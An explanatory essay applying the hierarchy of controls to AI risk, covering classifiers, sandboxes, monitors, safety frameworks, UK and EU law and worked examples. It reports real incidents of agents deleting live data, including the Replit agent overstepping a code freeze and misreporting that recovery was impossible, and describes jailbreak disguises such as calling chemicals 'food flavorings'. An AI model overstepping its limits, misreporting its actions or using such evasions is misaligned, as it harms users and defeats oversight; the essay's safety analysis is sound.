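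The evidence would have to be renewed as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. A result from a model that works on a task for an hour may not apply to one that works for a month and can tell when people are watching.

All of this evidence concerns the model's goals. Alignment training does not count as elimination while the model still has a dangerous ability, however long its record of good behaviour. To classify the training as elimination, the developer would have to show that the ability was gone.

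## Safeguards around the model and rules for its use

Alignment training leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place, so developers also put barriers around the model (engineering controls) and write rules for its users (administrative controls). According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, companies rely more on safeguards that operate once a model is in use than on attempts to limit its abilities, such as unlearning, because they can apply and test those safeguards more reliably.

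### Permissions, isolation and weight security

Permissions determine which tools, files and accounts an agent can use. Suppose a company has an agent check its invoices against its bank statements. The agent needs to read the statements but not to make payments. The company could give it a login and have the bank's software reject any payment it attempts. This is an active safeguard, because the software has to check every request. Or the company could give the agent a copy of the statements instead of a login. Then nothing has to reject payments, and the agent has no access to the account unless somebody has left a password in a file it can read.

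Permissions can also limit how an agent works. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists measures collected from earlier proposals, including stopping a model from setting itself new sub-goals or carrying out long tasks.

Isolation keeps an agent from reaching outside systems. A computer with no network hardware provides passive isolation. Developers more often use a sandbox, a closed software environment that intercepts each attempt to reach anything outside it. A sandbox is an active safeguard, and a flaw in its code may let the agent out.

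Passive isolation protects only if someone has built it. Claude models broke into real computers in the summer of 2026 after a setup mistake gave the models internet access. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) writes that AI companies moved quickly to tighten security after that summer's incidents, but argues that people cannot contain what they cannot see. That does not hold for a computer with no network hardware, which keeps an agent off the network whether or not anyone is watching. But an agent that can reach nothing is of little use, so companies will open gaps in the isolation. Verma's argument applies to those gaps, and each one needs an active safeguard.

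Securing a model's weights protects against thieves and against a model that tries to copy itself to another computer. The non-profit METR compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven of the companies had committed to securing the weights.

One passive way to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the only link out of the data centre carries one megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take more than 11 days, but written answers are so small that the link could still carry about 500 of them a second. The limit gives alarms and guards time to detect a theft, though it does not prevent one. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the company also needs locks, searches and perhaps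 a rule that nobody handles the weights alone.

| Control | Passive form | Active form | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent has no login | Software checks each request | No other login is within reach, and the list of allowed actions is correct |
| Isolation | No network hardware | Sandbox or firewall | Staff set it up as planned, and the software has no flaw the agent can use |
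| Weight security | A link too slow for quick copying | Locks and alarms | There is no other way out, and someone responds to the alarm |
| Classifiers | None | A program blocks dangerous exchanges | The program recognises the danger in time |
| Monitoring | None | A program or person watches the agent | The watcher notices, and can stop the agent |

### What classifiers achieve and what they cost

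A classifier can be a safeguard meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two versions of this safeguard. Anthropic trained the first version on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. For example, the rules allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. This version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer.

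The first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic then offered rewards to anyone who could break it, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on many questions.

Testers also found ways to disguise harmful prompts and answers. Some scattered a harmful question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answers. A classifier that checks only the answer may misclassify it as a recipe.

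Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a lightweight first stage, a probe that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on this system, reports that it uses one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

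| | First system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None in 1,700 hours of testing |

For a service that receives 100 million harmless requests a day, the improvement would cut wrongful refusals from about 380,000 a day to 50,000. Most of the people wrongly refused would be asking about chemistry or biology, so the burden would fall mainly on a small group, including scientists whose work the public needs.

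Testers found one serious weakness in the newer system in 198,000 attempts. That is a good result, but it depends partly on the testers, and an attacker with more time or a better idea may do better. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's summary of the UK AI Security Institute's first trends report, says that testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which will deter a casual user but not a determined group.

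Jailbreaks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Some cut the model's score on a test of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who succeeds may get bad advice. Anthropic does not rely on this, because the loss varied from one jailbreak to another and attackers may find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

Classifiers must also be fast, since they have to stop an answer before the user reads it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip that would return a result within about a millisecond, nearly 40 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip running the same model. They work for the company designing the chip, which has not yet made one. But if the cost of screening has already fallen to about 1%, it is a weak reason for a developer not to screen.

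### Watching what agents do

Unlike a classifier of this kind, which assesses one exchange, a monitor follows an agent through a whole task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or human review. Detection and response are both necessary. If a monitor detects on Friday night that an agent is deleting customer records, but nobody reads its report until Monday, the report helps the company investigate the loss but does not prevent it.

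The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the institute that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

A monitor that worked on last year's model may miss more on this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed, so a developer has to retest its monitors on each new model. This problem is unusual for an active safeguard. A smoke alarm, for example, doesn't become less effective as buildings get taller, because the smoke is no harder to detect. A developer should therefore be slow to remove a passive barrier on the basis of a monitor's past results.

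### Rules for users

A usage policy prohibits certain uses of a model, such as writing malware or running a disinformation campaign. It costs almost nothing and can cover uses that no classifier would recognise. But it stops only people who are willing to obey it or afraid of losing access. In workplaces, rules and training did little by themselves and more when somebody enforced them. A usage policy likewise needs a developer that can detect violations and close accounts.

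Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", make rules easier to enforce because someone who loses an account under their own name cannot simply open another. Uuk and colleagues describe proposals to use them for models that would be especially easy to misuse and for customers who generate very large amounts of output. They also note that a ban on high-stakes uses depends on these checks, since a developer cannot tell whether a request breaks the ban without knowing who is asking and why. Software can refuse to open an account without identification, so part of the check is an engineering control. But someone still has to decide which customers to trust, and criminals can use stolen identities. Neither usage rules nor identity checks do much to restrict someone who has downloaded the model's weights.

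A supplier can decide what it sells, but it may not be able to make a more powerful customer accept its terms. When Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on limits for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

Under a signed agreement, Anthropic would also have largely had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word and report any breach, because a supplier sees little of what a military does on classified networks. Anthropic's main penalty would have been to withdraw the models, a weak threat to a customer with another supplier ready. By contrast, a developer can read an ordinary customer's traffic and close the account the same day.

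A developer can make a policy less dependent on the customer by building some of it into the product. A model trained not to select targets for weapons would refuse anyone who asked, at least until someone retrained it. This only helps if the customer will accept such a model, and a government that rejects a restriction in a contract is unlikely to accept the same restriction in the software.

Some developers require a person to approve an agent's actions. Software can force the agent to wait for approval, but the protection comes from the person's judgement. If an agent proposes 480 actions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has one minute for each. After a few hundred harmless ones, many people would approve the next without reading it.

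The company could require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting a database. The reviewer then has time to think, but software has to recognise which actions are irreversible, so this depends on an active safeguard as well as a person. The reviewer should also see the action itself, not just the agent's description of it. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe the action wrongly, and an agent with a harmful goal might do so on purpose.

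### Rules developers set for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for dealing with severe risks. Most frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and if tests show that a model has crossed one, the developer must add safeguards before going further. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and even while it is still developing a model that reaches "Critical".

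All twelve companies that METR compared promised safeguards for released models. Nine stated conditions under which they would halt a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's novelty does not fully explain the low scores.

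Much of the weakness is in the wording. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often do not state who makes the final decision. Several measure their risk against their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. They scored only what companies had written, so a careless company with a precise document would get a higher mark than a careful one with a vague document.

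A framework depends on compliance more than most administrative controls do, because the company that must obey the rules also writes them, interprets them and can change them. The law has begun to change this. The EU's code of practice requires a framework from every developer that signs it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. That is a small sum for a company that can afford to train such models, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

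Documentation is the AI counterpart of the instructions that come with a machine. A model card, for example, describes what a model is for and where it performs badly. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use such documents unevenly and that most do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A hospital that reads in a model card that a model is unreliable on children's doses can avoid using it for them, but the card does not help hospitals that never read it or patients who do not know that their hospital uses AI.

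### What stands in for protective equipment

Protective equipment shields the exposed person without changing the hazard or the barriers around it. With AI, anyone may be exposed, so the nearest equivalent is a society's defences. If an AI system helps someone write malware, patched software and good backups limit the damage. If it helps someone spread a virus, vaccines, masks and clean indoor air limit the harm.

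Developers can contribute to these defences but cannot run them. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies sharing information about threats, supporting defensive research and helping to set up early warning systems. A developer might, for instance, give software makers access to a new model a month before anyone else so that they can find flaws in their own products.

Like goggles, these defences work only if people use them. Every organisation that runs a faulty program has to install the patch. A small water company with one technician may take months to do so, and attackers can look for organisations that haven't patched yet. Larger defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, also take years to build, and most of the people they would protect have no say in whether their government builds them.

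But societal defences are the only measures in the hierarchy that work regardless of which model an attacker uses. A patched computer is harder to attack whether the attacker has a careful company's model, a stolen one or an open-weight model with its refusals trained out. Data filtering, classifiers and usage policies protect people only from misuse of models whose developers adopt them. NIOSH's advice against relying on protective equipment alone depends on better controls being available. There may be none for a model whose weights are already public, and governments have to plan for that case whatever the best developers do.

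### What 831 proposals show

The MIT database gives a rough idea of which measures people propose. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* divides its 831 entries as follows.

| Category | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security controls | 101 | 12% |
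| Unclassified | 16 | 2% |

Testing and auditing is the largest group, with 127 of the measures. Only 32 concern the security of models and the computers they run on, and nine concern alignment.

The table's categories do not correspond to levels of the hierarchy, so the share of administrative measures can only be estimated. If every measure in the first three rows were administrative, the share would be 86%. But the operational row includes removing harmful material from training data, which is closer to minimisation, and managing access, which software can partly enforce. Leaving out the four operational groups most likely to contain technical measures, which have 160 entries, lowers the share to 67%. Probably between 67% and 86% of the proposals are therefore administrative, similar to the 83% of controls proposed by the hospital teams.

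The researchers warn that these counts of proposals do not show how important a measure is or how many companies have adopted it. They also did not assess effectiveness or cost. The counts depend partly on how finely each source divides its advice. One document might list ten ways to report an incident, while another might cover all of data filtering in one line. Two of the 13 documents, from the US standards institute NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the entries, or 45%.

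The database also cannot show why administrative measures are so common. Authors may prefer them because they are easy to write down and any company can adopt them. They may also have looked for something better and found nothing. The 13 documents mostly address organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI, so they are unlikely to recommend against building it.

### The case for low-ranked measures

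The measures at the bottom of the ordering can be applied quickly. A company can cut a network connection or close an account within minutes, whereas filtering training data cannot help a model that is already in use. AI companies were able to tighten the isolation of their models soon after the incidents of summer 2026, but they could not have retrained the models in that time.

Low-ranked measures are also easy to correct. When testers found the "food flavorings" trick, Anthropic built a better classifier without having to train a new Claude. If it had filtered too much chemistry out of the training data, restoring that knowledge would have taken much more work. A company can also adjust a barrier for different people, such as by letting a vaccine laboratory ask questions that it blocks for everyone else.

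Sometimes no control higher in the hierarchy is available. For example, a company that wants a good programming model probably cannot remove the model's ability to find software flaws, so it has to control how people use the model.

Experts seem to share this confidence in administrative measures. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. Between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the risk, that reporting incidents and sharing security information would do so. The range was 51% to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs, which is an engineering control. But Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Administrative controls usually fail because one of those things is missing, so the survey mostly shows how well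 experts think the rules would work if people followed them.

Because these safeguards are easy to adjust, a company under commercial pressure can also loosen one as quickly as it tightened it, and a tester can switch one off, as Anthropic's testers did before their models attacked real computers. When people are already exposed to a hazard, it makes sense to start with a low-ranked measure because it is quick to apply. But a developer designing its next model can use higher-ranked measures again, so speed is not a reason to rely only on low-ranked ones.

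### Safeguards that let a larger hazard be built

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* that safety measures could make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher, where falling could kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so the friend should refuse.

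Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails in this way, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

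The philosophers present as a puzzle the conclusion that people should not add safety measures to AI. They ask anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false. They do not object to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Much depends on the first premise. Suppose that AI without safeguards would fail early and kill 10,000 people, and that AI with safeguards would fail later and kill 100,000. If failure is certain in both cases, the safeguards increase expected deaths tenfold. But if they reduce the chance of failure to below 10%, they lower expected deaths.

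Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can prevent disasters from advanced AI for long, because the safeguards would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and that each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped build its own safeguards, the levels of protection and danger would fluctuate, and a disaster could happen in any period when protection fell short.

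These are strong reasons for pessimism if AI keeps getting more powerful without limit. If developers stopped making it more powerful at some point, the danger would stop growing and the safeguards would have time to catch up. The argument therefore supports limiting AI's power at least as well as it supports withholding safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow.

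The third premise is partly true of today's companies. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" abilities cannot be released until it has adequate safeguards, so a better classifier can lead directly to the release of a more dangerous model. The link between safeguards and the decision to build such models is weaker. According to their own employees, Anthropic and OpenAI have already built models that they cannot safely release, so a lack of safeguards did not stop them from building more capable models. If the classifiers were removed, those models would still exist and the people around them would be less protected.

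Companies can also learn from smaller failures, without giving up safeguards and waiting for a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led companies to tighten their isolation.

The argument does not apply equally to every level of the hierarchy. Classifiers, monitors and usage policies leave the whole hazard in place, so if they fail, a more powerful model does more damage. Removing a dangerous ability limits the damage as well as the chance of it. Cappelen and colleagues allow for something similar when they imagine handles fixed to the cliff. These help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so she may be better off despite the extra height.

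A developer that cites its safeguards as the reason it can release a more capable model should describe what the model could do if those safeguards failed, and compare that with the worst its previous model could do. If the new worst case is much worse, the developer has used the safeguards to justify taking on a greater hazard.

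## Carrying out an assessment and judging one

A company applies the hierarchy of controls by writing an assessment in which it records the hazards it found, the measures it considered and its reasons for choosing among them. The order of the steps matters because a team that starts with its favourite control will usually choose it.

### The procedure

1. Name the hazard. Describe the system as people will use it, including its tools and the ways someone might foreseeably misuse it, and decide how much risk would be acceptable.
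2. List options at every level of the hierarchy, from elimination down.
3. Choose the highest workable option, add lower ones where they help, and record the reason for rejecting each higher one.
4. Estimate the residual risk.
5. Check whether the chosen measures create new hazards or move risk to other people.
6. Repeat these steps until the residual risk is acceptable, and again whenever the system, its tools or its users change.

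Ziosi and colleagues put deciding what risk is acceptable in a planning stage, before anyone looks for hazards. Their example of a safety goal is "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A team that sets its limit after seeing the test results will be tempted to set it just above those results.

The reasons in step 3 need enough detail for an outsider to check them. Calling a measure "impractical" is too vague, but an outsider could check a claim that it would cost £40,000 a year and prevent one accident in ten years.

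For step 5, guidance from HSE, the British safety regulator, treats a measure that moves a hazard to other people differently from one that creates a new hazard. A fan that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but exposes people outside to the same fumes, so the employer should subtract the added risk from the benefit. Screens on a scaffold protect passers-by from falling tools, but the scaffolders who put them up could fall. The employer has to control that new hazard separately, and should not put up the screens if the risk to the scaffolders would still be larger than the risk to passers-by.

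The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer blocks so many chemistry questions that some customers move to an open-weight model with no safeguards. Part of the original risk has moved with them, and the developer should subtract that part from the benefit of blocking.

### What is "reasonably practicable"

A team could repeat these steps forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop. British law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The definition comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

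HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

The rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under the British test, an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves:

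adopt the measure unless cost ÷ benefit is grossly above 1

HSE has no formula for how far above 1 the ratio of cost to benefit must be to count as "gross", but believes it can be higher when the risk is greater. It also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. A company cannot justify leaving out a measure by saying it is short of money. If several options pass the test, it must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

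Two other parts of the guidance are relevant to AI developers. A practice that everyone in an industry follows may still not be good enough, so a developer could not defend a weak safeguard on the grounds that its competitors use it too. A measure that is too expensive to add to an existing plant may be reasonable in a new one, so a developer that rejects data filtering for a finished model has to consider it again for the next.

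HSE makes an exception when a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a hazardous design. HSE then cannot stop the business by rejecting the design, but it can still ask how to reduce the risk. It expects such exceptions to be rare, because there are usually several ways to achieve a business's purpose. A developer might argue that wide-ranging ability is essential to a general AI. This is a fair argument for keeping the ability to understand software, but a weak one for keeping detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious, which few customers need.

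The British test is a health and safety rule, so an assessor who applies it to lost data is using it outside that field. HSE also accepts that some harm will happen even when a company has done everything reasonable, and that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act contains an order of measures much like the three steps in Guide 51. Under Article 9(5), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must do the following:

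- eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible
- where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate
- give information, and where appropriate training, to the organisations that will use the system.

The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set beforehand.

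An earlier draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable because it did not allow for cost. The final wording is less strict but does not mention cost either. Read literally, it could require a feasible design even where the British test would excuse the company because of the expense. Another paragraph limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, which leaves room for legal argument. A new European standard, EN 18228, is meant to turn the article into a structured process, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026).

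None of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk category includes stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

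General-purpose models have separate rules, which the EU has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code agrees to identify the large-scale risks of its model, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess it before going ahead. It must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it can give each estimate as a word such as "moderate".

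Some of the code's requirements would improve any assessment. The European Commission asks developers to leave a safety margin, in case someone gets around a safeguard or testers have underestimated the model. Developers must explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. They must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, which shows how much safety depends on the safeguards.

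However, the code does not rank safety measures. It gives eight examples, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring inputs and outputs. A developer may choose whichever are appropriate and does not have to explain why it passed over the others. From December 2027, EU law will therefore prescribe an order of measures for a program that screens job applicants, but not for the general model the program may run on.

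### A coding agent with access to live data

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent does 50,000 tasks a year and can reach the live database, which holds the company's current customer records. It wrongly tries to delete live data once in every 10,000 tasks.

The company has two safeguards. A written instruction to the agent never to delete live data stops 80% of the attempts. A person must also approve the agent's changes, and catches 90% of the attempts that get past the instruction.

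| Stage | Calculation | Left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts | 50,000 × 1/10,000 | 5 |
| After the instruction | 5 × 0.2 | 1 |
| After human approval | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

The residual risk is 0.1 deletions a year, or one every ten years on average. The chance of at least one deletion in the next five years is about 39%.

The multiplication is correct only if the last factor describes the attempts that reach the reviewer. Suppose the company measured the 90% by showing the reviewer a random mixture of bad changes. It can use that figure here only if the instruction and the reviewer fail independently, meaning that attempts that get past the instruction are no harder to catch than any others.

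That is often untrue, because one mistake can defeat both safeguards. Suppose the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. The instruction doesn't stop it, because the agent doesn't think the data is live. It then describes the change to the reviewer as "clearing old test data", and the reviewer approves it.

If approval catches only half of the attempts that got past the instruction, 0.5 deletions remain each year instead of 0.1, and the chance of at least one in five years rises to about 92%. This increase comes only from changing the assumption about how the two safeguards' failures are related.

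Only about one attempt a year gets past the instruction, so the company can't learn the reviewer's true catch rate by waiting. It could plant realistic dangerous changes among the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Even then, 18 catches out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the residual risk could be as low as 0.01 deletions a year or as high as 0.3.

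An assessor who started at the top of the hierarchy would have considered other options first.

| Level | Option | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Use no agent | Reject: the company would lose the work of 50,000 tasks, and a narrower measure removes this route |
| Elimination of access | Let the agent work only on a copy of the database | Adopt |
| Substitution | Use a model that suggests changes but cannot carry them out | Reject: staff would have to carry out every task |
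| Engineering control | Have the database refuse deletion commands from the agent | Keep in reserve: staff could switch it off, and the agent could still overwrite records |
| Engineering control | Keep backups that the agent cannot reach | Adopt: they limit the damage from any cause |
| Administrative control | Instruct the agent and require approval | Keep approval for changes that staff are about to release |

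If the agent never has access to live data, all five attempts fail regardless of what the agent believes or how tired the reviewer is. The company no longer needs to know how failures of the instruction are related to failures of the reviewer.

This removes only one way of losing data. The agent might still write a faulty program that deletes records after staff release it, so approval for releases stays in the table. Step 5 also reveals a new hazard, because the copy contains customers' details and may have weaker protection than the original. The company should fill the copy with invented records where it can.

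Starting at the top of the hierarchy matters because the order in which safeguards are assessed changes how much each one appears to save. Suppose a deletion costs the company £200,000 and separating the agent from live data costs £40,000 a year. Compared with having no safeguards, the separation prevents five deletions a year and saves £1 million. But if the company has already added the instruction and the approval, the separation appears to prevent only 0.1 deletions a year and save £20,000, half of what it costs. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then reject it, though the British test might not, since a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

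The lower controls have made the separation, the better control, look like poor value, but they cost money too. Reviewing each task for one minute takes 833 hours a year, which at £50 an hour costs about £42,000, slightly more than the separation. If approval catches only half of what reaches it, the separation saves £100,000 a year and passes even the ordinary test, so the doubtful assumption of independence could have decided the result.

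### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems, was in effect at the time.

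Lemkin nominally had two safeguards, the freeze and a rule that the agent must wait for human approval. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes the approval rule as a directive to the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", so the rule relied on the agent itself to stop and ask. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands either.

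An assessor who multiplied the failure rates of the freeze and the approval rule would have counted one safeguard twice, since both depended on the agent following instructions. In the illustrative example, the same mistake would give an estimate of 0.1 deletions a year when the true figure was close to 1. Approval counts as a separate safeguard only if software holds the change until a person releases it.

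The agent was also a poor source of information about the damage. It told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so an investigator should rely on the record of the agent's commands.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Masad as saying the aim was "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. In the hierarchy's terms, the separation eliminates the agent's access, the planning mode substitutes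 a non-agentic system, and better restoration limits the damage. Replit could have considered all three measures before the incident.

One company's redesign does not protect another company's customers. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described how an agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. That is too short for a person watching the agent to notice and step in. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* that Crane blamed the tools' makers, while many people online blamed Crane. Later that year, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

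These cases show that agents can cause deletions this way, but not how often they do. Nobody has counted the tasks that ended without a deletion, so an assessor still has to get the starting rate from the company's own records and tests.

### Misuse of a general model in biology

The same steps are harder to apply when the hazard is a general model's ability to help someone make a dangerous virus. A developer can still name the hazard and list options at every level. It could decide not to build the model, offer a narrow one instead, or filter the training data. Lower in the hierarchy, it could use classifiers, check customers' identities, monitor their requests, and support vaccine research. The Frontier Model Forum lists filtering, unlearning, classifiers and monitoring among measures developers commonly use.

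The first difficulty is recording why the higher options failed. Feakins and colleagues rule out completely removing weapons knowledge in a single line of their worked example. A developer who copied that line into a real assessment would fail to consider partial removal, which experiments have shown to be possible in small models.

The main obstacle in the procedure is estimating the residual risk. The company with the coding agent can count its tasks and test its reviewer, but a developer would need to know how many people will try to make a virus, how often the model's help would determine whether they succeed, and how many people would die. For illustration, suppose the developer can narrow these numbers down to the following ranges.

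| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the model's help leads to a successful attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 100,000 |

The high estimate is a million times the low one. An expensive safeguard might be grossly disproportionate at the low estimate, but almost no safeguard would be at the high one. The code of practice would let the developer write "moderate" instead of a number, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to pay for another safeguard.

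Multiplying failure rates is also less reliable here, because an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 300 wordings has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The developer may close the account before then, but a universal jailbreak would make the 1% figure almost meaningless.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that if there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe, the severity seems to be infinite. They suggest that the British test eases this problem, because it lets whoever is responsible for the risk stop reducing it when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm were infinite, no cost could be out of proportion to it, and the test would always require the developer to abandon the model.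 To use the test, an assessor has to put a finite figure on the harm, and the answer will depend heavily on that figure.

A developer in this position can still make comparisons that don't need a total. It can test filtered and unfiltered versions of a small model on the same questions, or ask which design would leave the least dangerous model if every classifier failed. It also doesn't need to know the exact risk to judge measures that take few resources. A filter that adds less than 1% to training compute and does little harm to unrelated abilities would be difficult to reject as grossly disproportionate. The loss to vaccine researchers is harder to weigh, and might justify a separate model for them.

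The developer can write down a range for the residual risk, give the reasons for it, and name the person who decided to go ahead, but it cannot honestly report a small number. If the developer decides to publish the weights, step 6 will not help much, because the weights cannot be recalled after a later assessment.

### Signs of a paper exercise

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for assessments that merely confirm a decision the company has already made. A reader can often recognise one without technical knowledge. The following signs are worth looking for:

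- The company rejected the higher options without giving reasons, or never listed them. In the coding example, an assessment that began with the wording of the instruction would never have reached the question of access.
- The hazard fits the control suspiciously well. If a company names its hazard as "the agent disobeys instructions", better training looks like elimination. But the agent could still delete live data by mistake while trying to obey. A reader can ask whether the harm could happen even if the hazard, as the company defined it, were gone.
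- The same safeguard appears twice. Besides cases like Replit's, a developer might find that 4% of attacks succeed with its classifier switched on, then multiply by the classifier's 5% miss rate and report 0.2%. The 4% already included the classifier.
- The company set its limit for acceptable risk after the tests, or raised it when a model failed.
- Each hazard has an acceptable risk, but nobody has added them up. Twenty unrelated hazards that each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year have an 18% chance of causing at least one.
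- Nobody has signed for the remaining risk, and the assessment gives no conditions that would reopen it.

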